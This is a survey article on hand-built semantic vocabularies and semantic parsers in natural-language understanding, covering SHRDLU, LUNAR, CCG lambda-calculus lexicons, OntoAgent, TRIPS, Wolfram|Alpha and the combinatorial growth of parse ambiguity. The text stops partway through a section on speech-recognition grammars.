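# Hand-built semantic vocabularies and statistical parsers in natural-language understanding of the 2010s

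## The task of turning a sentence into an action

Natural-language understanding is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to make computers respond correctly to ordinary human language. In the 2010s, developers had two ways to get from a sentence to a response. They could use knowledge engineering, which meant writing down by hand what each word means, as logic or program code, along with rules for combining the words. Or they could collect examples of sentences with the right responses and train a statistical model on them. Most real systems mixed the two, and over the decade they came to rely much more on training.

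Percy Liang (2016), in *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding*, judges understanding by whether a system responds to a sentence with an appropriate action. In Liang's examples, the system should answer "What is the largest prime less than 10?" with 7 and "What is the tallest mountain in Europe?" with Mount Elbrus. Given "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow", it should remove those meetings from the user's calendar. The right action also depends on context, which is mathematics in the first example, geography in the second and a particular person's calendar in the third, so two people can type the same request about their meetings and rightly get different results.

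### Logical forms and the programs that run them

A common design puts an intermediate step between the sentence and the action. A program called a semantic parser first translates the sentence into a logical form, a formal expression with only one possible meaning. For the question about primes, the logical form is max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), which means the largest number that is in both the set of primes and the set of numbers below 10. A second program, the executor, then carries this out by finding the set {2, 3, 5, 7} and returning 7. For the mountain, the logical form is a database query and the executor is the database software. For the meetings, the logical form is a call to the calendar program, which deletes the entries.

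A parser translates a sentence into a logical form before anything acts on it because sentences and meanings do not match one to one. Lee, Gottschlich and Roth (2021) point out in *Toward Code Generation* that "The boy cannot go" and "it is not possible for the boy to go" have different grammar but the same meaning, so a parser should give them the same logical form. A single sentence can also have more than one meaning. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that a pyramid now standing on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go on top of a block already in the box. Each reading has its own logical form, and the parser has to choose one before anything moves.

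To build a logical form, a parser needs a lexicon and a grammar. The lexicon lists words with their grammatical categories and meanings. It might list "prime" as a noun whose meaning is the set of prime numbers. The entry for "less than" might specify that a number must follow, and that the result is the set of all numbers below it. The grammar contains the rules for combining these meanings. One rule joins a noun with a qualifying phrase on its right by taking the intersection of their sets. With these entries and this rule, the parser can turn "prime less than 10" into primes ∩ (−∞, 10).

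If the lexicon has no entry for "smaller than", the same question in slightly different words may get no logical form at all. Coverage is the share of questions that get a logical form. Suppose a program produces a logical form and an answer for eight out of ten questions, and six of those answers are right. Its coverage is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of given answers that are right, is 75 percent. Its recall, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 60 percent. A program that gives no answer whenever a sentence departs from its rules can have very high precision and still be useless to most of its users.

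### Two ideas from formal semantics

Formal semantics, which uses logic to study linguistic meaning, supplied the theory behind this design. The logician Richard Montague, who pioneered the field, saw "no important theoretical difference" between languages such as English and the formal languages of logicians. Liang credits formal semantics with two ideas on which semantic parsers rely.

The first comes from model theory, the part of logic that relates symbols to the things they stand for. The symbol "primes" in the logical form is a label that has no meaning until an executor looks it up in some context and finds the set {2, 3, 5, …}. This lets engineers separate knowledge of language from knowledge of the world. A person can understand the question about the largest prime without working out the answer. Similarly, a parser can correctly translate the question about mountains even if the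 database has the wrong height for Elbrus, and engineers can correct that height without changing the grammar.

The second idea is compositionality, the principle that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. Scholars often attribute it to Gottlob Frege. In practice, it lets a small lexicon cover many phrases. A lexicon with 50 nouns and 50 qualifying phrases has 100 entries, and a single rule of combination turns them into 2,500 phrases, most of which nobody had to think of in advance.

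Neither idea guarantees that English will fit the scheme. When a customer tells a flight-booking system "I'm in Boston and would like to go to Portland", the useful logical form is a request for flights from Boston to Portland, although no word in the sentence means "flight". Liang concedes that purely compositional methods fail where language and logical form differ like this, and that designers often choose logical forms to suit the application. Even the simple question "How many primes are less than 10?" goes beyond first-order logic, the standard textbook logic of "every" and "some", because the machine must build a set and count its members. To handle such questions, designers must add a counting operation to the language of logical forms.

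### SHRDLU and LUNAR

Long before the 2010s, people had built working systems that turned sentences into actions. Two famous ones from the early 1970s used linguistic knowledge that their builders wrote by hand.

Terry Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) describes the program that became known as SHRDLU. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks and pyramids around a table. It had a vocabulary of 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process a sentence. A user could order it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put it into the box. To comply, the program had to work out what "one" and "it" referred to, identify the block in its grip, set that block down and pick up a taller one. It kept a record of its goals, so it could also answer "why did you do that?" several times in a row, until the answer was that the user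 had asked it to. For the ambiguous sentence about the pyramid, the block and the box, it used the current scene to rule out the reading that made no sense there.

In Winograd's sample dialogue, the user also typed "steeple", which was not in the dictionary, and the program immediately stopped and reported the word as unknown. The user then defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one. A user could therefore fill a gap in the vocabulary with a single line, as long as SHRDLU already had definitions for the terms used to explain the new word.

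LUNAR had working scientists as its intended users. William Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, explains that NASA supported it so that geologists could ask in plain English about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 moon rocks. It had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. A geologist could ask about aluminum without having to know the code under which the database listed it. LUNAR translated each question into what Woods calls a "disposable program" and ran it against the data. A request for the samples with silicon in them, for example, would come out as

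`(FOR EVERY X1 / (SEQ SAMPLES) : (CONTAIN X1 OVERALL SILICON) ; (PRINTOUT X1))`

which tells the machine to go through the samples one at a time, keep each one that contains silicon, and print its name. Behind CONTAIN and PRINTOUT stood subroutines that programmers had written, and these did the work of the executor.

Geologists tried an early version of LUNAR at a lunar science conference in 1971 and typed in 111 questions, according to Vice's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*. Woods reports that it answered 78 percent of the questions correctly. Another 12 percent failed because of clerical slips, such as dictionary errors, and 10 percent because of serious parsing or interpretation problems. This was a striking result for 1971, and the geologists had received no instructions about phrasing. But the test was lenient, since it left out comparatives, which LUNAR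 could not yet handle, and any question that was not about the contents of the database. Counting the 12 percent as successes, for a total of 90 percent, would be too generous to a hand-built dictionary, because someone has to find and correct the slips, and new entries bring new ones.

### Why they stayed in their small worlds

Woods's method for reaching high coverage was to extend the system whenever it failed to handle a sentence, and to repeat this until failures were rare. He thought this worked in a narrow subject, where people want to say a limited number of things, but was much harder to finish in a broad one.

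Yorick Wilks (1976), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, argued that the trouble lay in SHRDLU's word meanings. Its definition of "pick up" was a procedure for a robot arm, which grasps an object and then raises its hand. That procedure doesn't help with "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". Outside the toy world, a "block" can also be an obstruction or a mental inhibition. Wilks found only one clearly ambiguous word in the system, "contain", which is slightly unfair, since in Winograd's dialogue the program asks which of two senses of "on top of" the user means. But his general complaint is right, because a toy world with one sense for nearly every word spares its builder the problem of ambiguity that, as Wilks recalled, had sunk machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s.

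Winograd disagreed, maintaining that SHRDLU's language programs did not depend on any special subject. Woods made a similar claim and supported it by applying his method of interpretation first to airline schedules and then to moon rocks. Both had a point about the grammar and the general machinery. But Woods also lists what a builder must specify afresh for each application, including the predicates, functions and commands, which supply most of the words' meaning. By about 1974 Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system on different principles. Wilks, despite his criticism, thought the field had dropped SHRDLU partly because of fashion and that nobody had shown it to be fundamentally wrong.

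### The statistical turn of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, researchers in language processing adopted statistical methods that had already succeeded in speech recognition. They collected examples of inputs paired with the desired outputs and fitted a model to them instead of writing rules. More data and faster computers steadily improved the results.

Liang observes that when rule-based methods fell out of favour, so did the problem of full understanding. Much of the field moved to tasks such as sorting documents by topic, labelling words as nouns or verbs, and working out the grammatical structure of sentences, none of which ends in an answer or an action. Even question-answering systems came to rely on a shallow analysis of the question and a search through a very large body of text. A statistical program that labelled nouns better than a set of rules had therefore not outperformed LUNAR,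 because it was attempting a different task.

A smaller group of researchers continued this work. Lee and colleagues describe an early system by Zelle and Mooney that learned its own rules for turning sentences into database queries. For years such systems learned from sentences paired with their correct logical forms, so experts still did a good deal of work by hand, now preparing examples instead of writing rules. The trained systems were also limited to narrow subjects at first. Nearly a decade of this research centered on a collection of just 880 questions about United States geography, such as "what is the highest point in the largest state?" Researchers began to train parsers from answers alone only around 2010, and moved to broader databases soon after.

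### Five parts, and a choice for each

A system that turns sentences into actions has at least five parts, and its builders can write or train each of them separately. The history therefore involves more than a single choice between symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules and formulas, and statistical ones, though people often describe it as a contest between the two. Four of the parts have already appeared: the language of logical forms, the lexicon, the grammar and the executor. The fifth ranks the readings of a sentence that has more than one. LUNAR could not weigh whole readings against each other for plausibility, and Woods relied on general preferences and on restrictions about which words go together. A statistical parser scores each reading using weights learned from examples.

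| Part | What it does | Hand-built version | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning language | Fixes what a logical form can express | LUNAR's notation, with FOR, EVERY and CONTAIN | A neural network's internal numbers, with no explicit formula |
| Lexicon | Pairs words with meanings | SHRDLU's dictionary | Entries that a program derives from sentences and their logical forms |
| Grammar | Combines word meanings into sentence meanings | SHRDLU's grammar programs | Rules that a program derives from sentences and database queries |
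| Ranking | Picks one reading out of several | LUNAR's preferences and restrictions | Weights that raise the score of readings that fit the examples |
| Executor | Carries out the logical form | LUNAR's subroutines | A neural network that goes straight from sentence to action |

The trained semantic parsers of the 2010s mostly fell in the middle of this table. Their builders usually took the logical language and the executor as given and trained the ranking. They also tended to write the lexical entries for names, dates and numbers by hand, and Liang remarks that the hard-coded rules often mattered as much as the training examples. Some went further and wrote a deliberately crude grammar that allowed many nonsensical parses, then relied on the learned weights to reject them. Systems that trained all five parts were still a novelty in 2016. Liang described neural networks that learned to go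 from sentence to behaviour without separating parsing from execution. He judged that they were simpler in design but needed more data, and he left open whether they could learn complex logical reasoning.

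## Word meanings written by hand as functions

A lexical entry, such as the one for "less than", has to be exact enough for a program to plug one word's meaning into another's. Many semantic parsers of the 2010s achieved this by treating each word's meaning as a mathematical function.

### Lambda notation

A function takes an input and returns an output. Lambda notation is a way to write a function without naming it. For example, `λx. x + 2` is the function that takes a number x and returns x plus 2. The λ marks the input, and the part after the dot is the output. Applying the function to 5 means replacing x with 5 in that part, which gives 5 + 2, or 7.

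The output can also be true or false. `λx. cube(x)` takes an object and returns true if it is a cube. This function is equivalent to the set of all cubes, because it returns true for exactly the members of that set. A function can also take another function as its input. `λf. λx. f(x) ∧ red(x)`, where ∧ means "and", takes a property f and returns the property of having f and being red. If f is the property of being a cube, the result is the property of being a red cube, so this function is a reasonable meaning for the adjective "red".

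The word "the" needs one more symbol, the Greek letter iota. `ιx. cube(x)` means the one thing that is a cube. In *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, Zettlemoyer and Collins (2012) define it to produce an error if there are no cubes or more than one. This is often too strict for a robot. *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (Artzi and Zettlemoyer, 2013) uses directions for moving around simulated hallways, where more than one chair may be in view when someone writes "the chair". Its program picks a chair by how close it is and whether it is in front.

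### From four entries to a command

Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) pairs each of these functions with a category, which specifies what the word can combine with. The basic categories include N for a noun, NP for a noun phrase and S for a sentence. A word of category A/B needs a B on its right, and the two together make an A. A word of category A\B needs its B on the left. Here is a lexicon for a toy robot:

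| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| cube | `N` | `λx. cube(x)` |
| red | `N/N` | `λf. λx. f(x) ∧ red(x)` |
| the | `NP/N` | `λf. ιx. f(x)` |
| drop | `S/NP` | `λx. drop(x)` |

To parse "drop the red cube", the program can begin with "red", which needs a noun on its right and has one in "cube". Whenever two neighbours fit together like this, the program applies the function of the word that needed something to the meaning of its neighbour. So it replaces f in the entry for "red" with the function for "cube". "Red cube" is then a noun with the meaning

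`λx. cube(x) ∧ red(x)`

"The" also needs a noun on its right, and "red cube" is now a noun. The same kind of replacement makes "the red cube" a noun phrase that means

`ιx. cube(x) ∧ red(x)`

"Drop" needs a noun phrase. Putting this one in place of x gives a complete sentence with the logical form

`drop(ιx. cube(x) ∧ red(x))`

The executor finds the one object that is both a cube and red, and runs the robot's routine for dropping things. That routine is ordinary program code, and the lexicon only connects the English word to it.

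Some words need two inputs. Zettlemoyer and Collins give "borders" the category `(S\NP)/NP` and the meaning `λx. λy. borders(y, x)`. In "Utah borders Idaho", the word first combines with Idaho on its right to give `λy. borders(y, idaho)`, which still needs one input. It then combines with Utah on its left to give `borders(utah, idaho)`. The entry has y before x in `borders(y, x)` because the verb combines with its object before its subject.

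### Two sentences that need new entries

Suppose a user now types "get rid of the red one". The lexicon has "the" and "red" but nothing for "get rid of" or "one". Separate entries for "get", "rid" and "of" would not work, because no useful meaning for "rid" would combine with the others to give the right result. But an entry can cover several words. Zettlemoyer and Collins use one for "the Mississippi", which means the river, although "Mississippi" by itself means the state. Similarly, an engineer can give "get rid of" the category `S/NP` and the meaning `λx. drop(x)`. The engineer has to consider the robot's situation as well as the English, since dropping the cube is fine if the robot is holding it over a bin but not if the user expected it to leave the room.

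The word "one" is harder to define. An entry that treats it as a noun for any object, `λx. object(x)`, produces `drop(ιx. object(x) ∧ red(x))`. This fails when the table holds both a red cube and a red ball, because both fit the description, although a person who had just been talking about cubes would know that the cube was meant. A better entry has to call a routine that searches back through the conversation for the last kind of thing mentioned. SHRDLU, Winograd's block-moving program, could handle "one" this way.

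"Drop it by the cube" needs a similar routine for "it", plus an entry for "by". It also needs a change to the entry for "drop", which takes an object but not a place. The engineer could write a second entry for "drop" with two inputs, but would then have to do the same for "put", "leave" and every other verb that can take a place. Artzi and Zettlemoyer avoid this by treating a command as a description of an action. Their logical form for "move to the chair" is `λa. move(a) ∧ to(a, ιx. chair(x))`, which describes any action a that is a move and has the chair as its destination. The entry for "to" is then `λx. λa. to(a, x)`, a two-place function that relates an action to a landmark.

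Applied to the toy robot, their method needs these entries:

| Word | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| drop | `S/NP` | `λx. λa. drop(a) ∧ object(a, x)` |
| by | `(S\S)/NP` | `λy. λf. λa. f(a) ∧ near(a, y)` |

If the routine for "it" returns a block called b7, the sentence comes out as

`λa. drop(a) ∧ object(a, b7) ∧ near(a, ιx. cube(x))`

A single entry for "by" now works with every verb, but the engineer has to rewrite all the verbs already in the lexicon. The executor is also harder to build, because it can no longer just call a routine named drop and must search for an action that fits the whole description. The new entry still doesn't cover "the cube by the box", where "by" modifies a noun and needs a separate entry, or "drop it by the office", where "drop by" means something like "deliver".

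Artzi and Zettlemoyer wrote 141 entries by hand for their system, working from 12 sets of directions, and had a program learn the rest. Other projects of the period aimed to write down the vocabulary of ordinary English, with meanings that could be reused across applications.

### OntoAgent

Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have built one of these vocabularies for OntoAgent, a design for software agents that use language. The vocabulary consists of an ontology, which describes concepts such as SURGERY independently of any language, and a lexicon, which links English words and phrases to those concepts. *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence* (McShane, English and Nirenburg, 2022) reports that the ontology has around 9,000 concepts, with an average of 15 properties each.

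The description of SURGERY classifies it as a medical event. The person who performs it is typically a surgeon, more broadly a physician, and most broadly any human. The one who undergoes it is typically a medical patient but can be any animal. The instruments include scalpels and forceps, and the cause is a disease or an injury. Grading the possibilities lets a program rank the usual case highest while still accepting an emergency operation by someone who is not a physician.

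The lexicon has an entry for the whole construction "someone performs surgery on someone". Its grammatical half gives the pattern, which is a subject, the words "perform surgery on", and an object. Its other half creates an instance of SURGERY, puts the meaning of the subject into a slot called AGENT and puts the meaning of the object into a slot called THEME. This is a two-place function like "borders", except that the slots have names. From "Yesterday Dr. Jones performed surgery on Mary Smith", the program produces

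```
SURGERY-1
  AGENT  HUMAN-1
  THEME  HUMAN-2
  TIME   ((find-anchor-time) -1 DAY)
```

along with records that HUMAN-1 has the title Dr. and the surname Jones, and that HUMAN-2 is Mary Smith. The last line is a call to a procedure that finds out when the sentence was written and subtracts a day. So "yesterday" has a piece of program as its meaning, just as "it" and "one" did for the toy robot.

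The properties in the ontology help resolve ambiguous words. In "The surgeon just started the operation", "operation" could refer to SURGERY or MILITARY-OPERATION, but a surgeon is the typical agent only of SURGERY. This works only if the people who write the entries use their labels consistently. In the published example, the description of SURGERY puts the patient under BENEFICIARY, while the lexical entry puts Mary Smith under THEME. The printed description is an excerpt, so this may not be an error, but a limit on who can be the BENEFICIARY cannot check a THEME.

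Short, common words can take more work to define than technical ones. One of the entries for "yes", covering its use as an answer, has instructions to find the open question in the conversation and mark its proposition as true. A matching entry for questions that begin with "did" leaves a slot open for the answer.

McShane and colleagues defend this labour by arguing that systems for narrow subjects do not grow into broad ones. Their example is a flight-booking program that uses a single label, "Show Flight", for both the act of requesting and the thing requested, which is convenient in that program but useless elsewhere. For the same reason, they want people to record knowledge at the most general level that is still true, so that a description of asking a question applies in both a hospital and a kitchen. Their argument seems right to me about reuse, but it does not show that anybody can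 finish a broad system.

### The TRIPS lexicon

TRIPS is a parser from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and the University of Rochester. Allen and Teng (2017) report in *Broad Coverage, Domain-Generic Deep Semantic Parsing* that it has a lexicon of about 9,000 dictionary headwords and a grammar of about 550 rules, both built by hand. Like OntoAgent's, its lexicon links words to concepts in an ontology.

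The entry for "eat" is two lines long. One line assigns the word to the concept CONSUME, which it shares with "drink" and "nibble". The other names a template that makes the grammatical subject the AGENT and the object the AFFECTED, the thing the event changes. Everything else comes from the concept, where the AGENT should be a living organism and the AFFECTED something edible. These are preferences, so the parser can still handle "my car drinks gas", with a small penalty.

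Templates can also supply what a sentence leaves unstated. For "The man tried to leave", the output includes

```
(F w1 ONT::TRY :agent m1 :formal d1)
(F d1 ONT::DEPART :agent m1)
```

Here w1 is the trying, d1 is the leaving and m1 is the man. The man appears in both lines because the template for "try" makes its subject also the subject of the following verb. Without that, the lines would show that someone tried something and that it involved leaving, but not who was to leave.

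Allen and Teng address the problem of "drop it by the cube" with a general grammar rule. Other verb dictionaries include a destination in the meaning of "push" to cover "He pushed the box into the room". TRIPS has only the plain sense of pushing something, and the rule adds that when a phrase for a path follows a verb of causing, the object ends up where the phrase indicates. The same rule covers "He combed his dog to sleep", and a variant covers "He sneezed the dust off the table", a use that would not reasonably be listed under "sneeze" in a dictionary.

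Nine thousand headwords are far too few for arbitrary English, so the team also used WordNet, a database of over 100,000 English words and phrases that links each sense to more general ones. They mapped some of WordNet's senses to TRIPS concepts by hand, and a program uses these mappings to place other words. "Attenuate", for instance, is missing from TRIPS. The program looks it up in WordNet and moves up to the more general "decrease", which is mapped to the TRIPS concept DECREASE. It then copies the templates of the words already under that concept, which allows both "They attenuated the pressure" and "The pressure attenuated". Some copied templates will be wrong for the new word, but Allen and Teng accept this because a missing template can block a correct parse.

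They reported that the parser was 70 to 80 percent accurate, by their own measure, on dialogue and moderately complex text. A year later, Allen, Bahkshandeh and colleagues (2018) described a more informative test in *Effective Broad-Coverage Deep Parsing*. They ran TRIPS on 60 sentences from biology papers, removing one component at a time, and scored both the logical forms and the facts about proteins and other molecules that further rules extracted from those forms. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, calculated here over pieces of a logical form or single facts instead of whole answers.

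| Version | Logical forms | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.63 | 83.28 |
| Without entries derived from WordNet | 86.53 | 82.21 |
| Without advice from statistical parsers | 78.92 | 69.75 |
| Without recognition of names | 67.82 | 12.30 |
| Core system alone | 55.52 | 10.99 |

The top row overstates TRIPS's accuracy because the researchers made the correct logical forms by editing its own output. They also warn that the scores do not measure how it would perform on full papers. The differences between the rows are more useful. Without the lists and programs that recognize names of genes and proteins, TRIPS still built much of each logical form, but it extracted almost no usable facts. WordNet made little difference because it has few of the technical words in these sentences. The hand-built core provided a good structure for meanings, but in this subject it depended on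 other resources for the details.

### Wolfram|Alpha

The best-known hand-built vocabulary of the period reached the public in 2009 as a website. Wolfram|Alpha answers typed questions by calculation, using data that its staff have collected and checked. Stephen Wolfram (2019), in *Wolfram|Alpha at 10*, defines understanding a question as translating it into the Wolfram Language, the company's programming language. "What was the gdp of france in 1975?" becomes

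`Entity["Country", "France"][Dated["GDP", 1975]]`

and the computer can run this at once. The logical form is a piece of working code, so there is no further step between a concept and an action.

The people who write the translations are called "linguistic curators". Wolfram had wondered whether traditional grammar would help them, but found that it didn't fit the often ungrammatical things people type very well. The curators instead write many simple rules that act together on a piece of text. Experts in each subject maintain the data and have to decide, for example, whether the Great Pyramid is a building. A couple of hundred people were working on the project before it launched.

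Wolfram maintains that this store of facts also resolved much of the ambiguity that had troubled earlier systems. The system has data about Apple the company and apple the fruit. Since only the fruit has a vitamin content and only the company has a net income, "apple vitamin C" and "apple net income" each have one sensible reading. To choose among the many towns called Springfield, the system can compare location, population and fame, and it lets the user correct the choice.

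This argument works well for short questions that name a thing and one of its properties. OntoAgent and TRIPS similarly rule out readings with general restrictions, such as requiring a surgeon or an edible object. SHRDLU checked readings against its table of blocks, and Wolfram|Alpha does the same with far more facts. But facts about the world do not help when both readings make sense, as with "apple price", or when a system must work out what "it" refers to in a conversation.

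Wolfram, the company, claims a success rate of over 95 percent for understanding web queries in "well-developed domains". The product page that gives this figure describes no test, and the company decides which domains count as well developed. On the same page, the company advertises "Complex Linguistics, Not Statistics", but credits the system's performance partly to the analysis of billions of user queries. So people wrote the rules, and they used a great deal of data to decide which rules to write.

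### One application's functions or general concepts

The toy robot's word "drop" maps directly to a routine that drops things. This is quick to build and easy to test, and the narrow setting keeps out most ambiguity. The drawback appears when somebody wants a second application. Allen and Teng complain that a parser made for one robot is no use for another, let alone for a database.

Using general concepts postpones the application-specific work but does not remove it. A computer cannot carry out SURGERY or DECREASE, so each application needs rules that translate such concepts into its own terms. In the biology system, one such rule turns the TRIPS concept START into the biological event ACTIVATE. That single rule covers "RAS activates RAF", "RAF is activated by RAS" and "the activation of RAF by RAS", because the parser gives all three the same basic logical form. The team also used the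 same lexicon, ontology and grammar for a program that exchanged text messages with teenagers about their asthma, and for one that discussed building with blocks.

A general vocabulary brings back ambiguity that a narrow one avoids. *The Role of Semantic Parsing in Understanding Procedural Text* (2023) notes that TRIPS may interpret "run" as managing something when the text is about physical activity. A parser with a lexicon written for a walking robot would have only one sense of "run" and could not make this mistake.

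Wolfram chose not to fit all knowledge into one ontology. Each subject gets whatever code suits it, which makes it easy to include the methods of astronomy or finance along with the data. The drawback is that every new area needs an expert and, by Wolfram's own account, brings its own complications, however good the existing frameworks are.

### How finely to divide meanings

Whoever writes a lexicon must also decide when two uses of a word are different senses. In *A Broad-Coverage Deep Semantic Lexicon for Verbs*, Allen, An and colleagues (2020) compared the existing resources. WordNet divides 11,531 verbs into 13,782 senses. VerbNet, which groups verbs by the sentence patterns they allow, puts 4,577 verbs into 329 classes. TRIPS had 2,567 verbs and 980 types of event.

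Fine distinctions in meaning give a parser more chances to choose wrongly and people more entries to write and keep consistent, but coarse ones may make the output too vague to act on. VerbNet puts "abate", "gray", "hybridize" and "reverse" in one class, with one rule about what follows from each. A program that relied on this rule could infer that something had changed, but not that a storm had weakened or that someone's hair had lost its colour.

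OntoAgent compromises by mapping both "cook" and "bake" to the concept PREPARE-FOOD and specifying in the entry for "bake" that the food is a baked good and the instrument an oven. This keeps the ontology small while preserving the difference. It also puts part of the knowledge about baking in the lexicon, attached to an English word, so anyone adding another word for baking has to find that knowledge or repeat it.

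To get finer distinctions without writing them all by hand, Allen and colleagues had TRIPS parse WordNet's definitions, such as "cause to die" for "kill", and turn them into new concepts with rules about what follows from them. The result, COLLIE-V, has 9,654 verbs and 6,516 concepts, and the program derived most of both. Two people judged a sample of the rules and found 62.4 percent correct or at least valid. The system had itself rejected another 16.7 percent, and the remaining 20.9 percent were undetected errors. The parser needed a good lexicon to interpret the definitions correctly. For example, it picked the wrong sense of "shoot" in the definition of "catapult", "to shoot forth", and the system inferred that catapulting something may injure it.

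### The three projects in the age of language models

The latest evidence on TRIPS is from 2023. *The Role of Semantic Parsing in Understanding Procedural Text* describes a system in which a neural network works on the logical forms that TRIPS produces.

Language models can now call on Wolfram|Alpha and the Wolfram Language for computed answers while responding to a user. The company connected Wolfram|Alpha to ChatGPT in March 2023, and *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (Wolfram, 2026) announced a wider offer in February 2026. The company now promotes exact calculation and its human-curated data with "unambiguous semantics". Language models can already understand loosely worded English, an ability that was once the website's most striking feature.

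OntoAgent is still being developed around hand-built knowledge. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) report that after three decades of work it has about 9,000 concepts, much the same as four years earlier, and about 30,000 word senses. They say that knowledge-based AI has a cost problem and propose that language models write the entries while people check them.

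Nirenburg and colleagues tested the method on nine sentences of instructions for replacing a fuse on a ship. OntoAgent's analyzer found that six words, including "fuse", "bin" and "retrieve", were missing from the lexicon, and that two more were listed without the right sense. These gaps suggest limited coverage, since the text is short and most of the words are ordinary. Claude 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, then proposed nine lexical entries, including one for "power panel", and two new concepts. All of them passed an automatic check against the ontology. The researchers present this as a test of whether the method can work at all, and have not measured its accuracy or savings on a larger scale.

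One of the nine entries links "fuse" to the existing concept CIRCUIT-BREAKER, with some added restrictions. Both devices cut off the current when it gets too high, so the match is good enough for many purposes and avoids adding another concept to the ontology. But the instructions were mainly about replacing the fuse, and a sailor resets a circuit breaker instead of replacing it. The automatic check tests things like whether a slot that requires a physical object contains one. The entry passes because a circuit breaker is a physical object, so a person who knows about fuses still has to read it.

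## Grammars written by hand and the choice among readings

A word like "by" needs one entry for "drop it by the cube", where the phrase modifies the verb, and another for "the cube by the box", where it modifies a noun. But the parser can often apply either entry to the same sentence, so it produces several logical forms when the speaker meant only one.

### Five ways to move a pyramid

Dukes (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 6*, describes a contest to translate typed commands into instructions for a simulated robot arm. One command in the data is "Move the pyramid on the blue cube on the gray one". Suppose that a routine has already worked out that "one" means a cube, and that the lexicon has two entries for "on":

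| Use of "on" | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a thing | `(N\N)/NP` | `λy. λf. λx. f(x) ∧ on(x, y)` |
| Gives a destination | `(S\S)/NP` | `λy. λf. λa. f(a) ∧ onto(a, y)` |

The entry for describing things combines with a noun on its left and narrows it down. The entry for destinations combines with a whole command on its left and adds the place where the object should end up. Both phrases in the sentence can use either entry, and "on the gray one" can also describe the blue cube instead of the pyramid. The grammar allows five combinations:

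| Bracketing | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| move [the pyramid] [on the blue cube on the gray one] | Put the pyramid on the blue cube, which stands on the gray one |
| move [the pyramid on the blue cube] [on the gray one] | Take the pyramid off the blue cube and put it on the gray one |
| move [the pyramid on [the blue cube on the gray one]] | Take the pyramid from the top of a stack of three and put it somewhere |
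| move [[the pyramid on the blue cube] on the gray one] | Take a pyramid that rests on both cubes and put it somewhere |
| move [the pyramid] [on the blue cube] [on the gray one] | Put the pyramid on the blue cube and also on the gray one |

The top two rows have these logical forms:

`λa. move(a) ∧ object(a, ιx. pyramid(x)) ∧ onto(a, ιy. cube(y) ∧ blue(y) ∧ on(y, ιz. cube(z) ∧ gray(z)))`

`λa. move(a) ∧ object(a, ιx. pyramid(x) ∧ on(x, ιy. cube(y) ∧ blue(y))) ∧ onto(a, ιz. cube(z) ∧ gray(z))`

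Most people would immediately reject the bottom two rows, since a pyramid rarely rests on two cubes and can't go to two places. That leaves three readings. The contest's web page, SemEval's *Supervised Semantic Parsing of Robotic Spatial Commands*, also lists three plausible readings for a nearly identical command. An engineer could reduce these to two by writing an entry for "move" that requires exactly one destination, but the robot would then not understand "move the pyramid".

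In a world of blocks, a program can use the scene to choose between readings. The contest organizers supplied a program that takes a description such as "the red cube on the blue block" and returns the squares of the board where something matches it. If the only pyramid stands on a blue cube and the gray cube is free, the robot should take the pyramid off the blue cube. If the pyramid stands on the board and the blue cube is on top of the gray one, the blue cube must be the destination. Winograd's SHRDLU did a similar check in 1971. The method works very well when the program has a complete description of the scene, but it is no use for newspaper text, which comes without one.

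### How the count grows

In *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, Church and Patil (1982) showed how the number of readings grows as a sentence gets longer. "Put the block in the box on the table" has only two readings, because "put" needs a destination. Adding "in the kitchen" brings the number to five. Five readings are easy to check one by one, but longer sentences have far more.

The count comes from the different ways to divide the sentence into the thing to move and the place to put it. If the thing is "the block", the place is "in the box on the table in the kitchen", which has two readings, because either the table or the box could be in the kitchen. If the thing is "the block in the box", the place is "on the table in the kitchen", which has one reading. If the thing is "the block in the box on the table", that description has two readings and the place, "in the kitchen", has one. The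 total is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. With a fourth phrase, the same method gives 14.

| Phrases after "put the block" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 | 4,862 |

Mathematicians call these the Catalan numbers. The number for n phrases is

`Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n−1)`

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For three phrases this is 20 − 15 = 5. With "move", which can do without a destination, the count runs one step ahead, at 2, 5 and 14 for one, two and three phrases.

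Church and Patil checked the theory on their own parser with sentences like "It was the number of products of products of products". The parser found exactly the predicted number of analyses each time, up to 4,862 for nine prepositional phrases. Ambiguous words add more. In "to total with products near profits", the word "total" can be a noun, which makes "to total" another prepositional phrase and gives five readings, or a verb, which gives two more, for seven in all.

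They suggested that a parser could count the phrases and look up the full set of these analyses in a table, since every bracketing is possible, instead of building them one at a time. Later steps would then rule some out. Parsers since then save work in a related way, by storing only once any part that many analyses share. This makes it practical to keep thousands of readings, but the program still has to choose one before it can act.

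### A grammar for ordering pizza

A developer building a single application can avoid most of this ambiguity by writing a very small grammar. Speech-recognition systems often used such grammars, and *Semantic Interpretation for Speech Recognition (SISR) Version 1.0* (2007), published by the web standards body W3C, defines a common format for adding meanings to them. The developer writes rules for the word sequences that the recognizer should accept and attaches tags to those rules. A tag is a snippet of JavaScript that runs when its rule matches, so a single file defines both what people can say and what it means.

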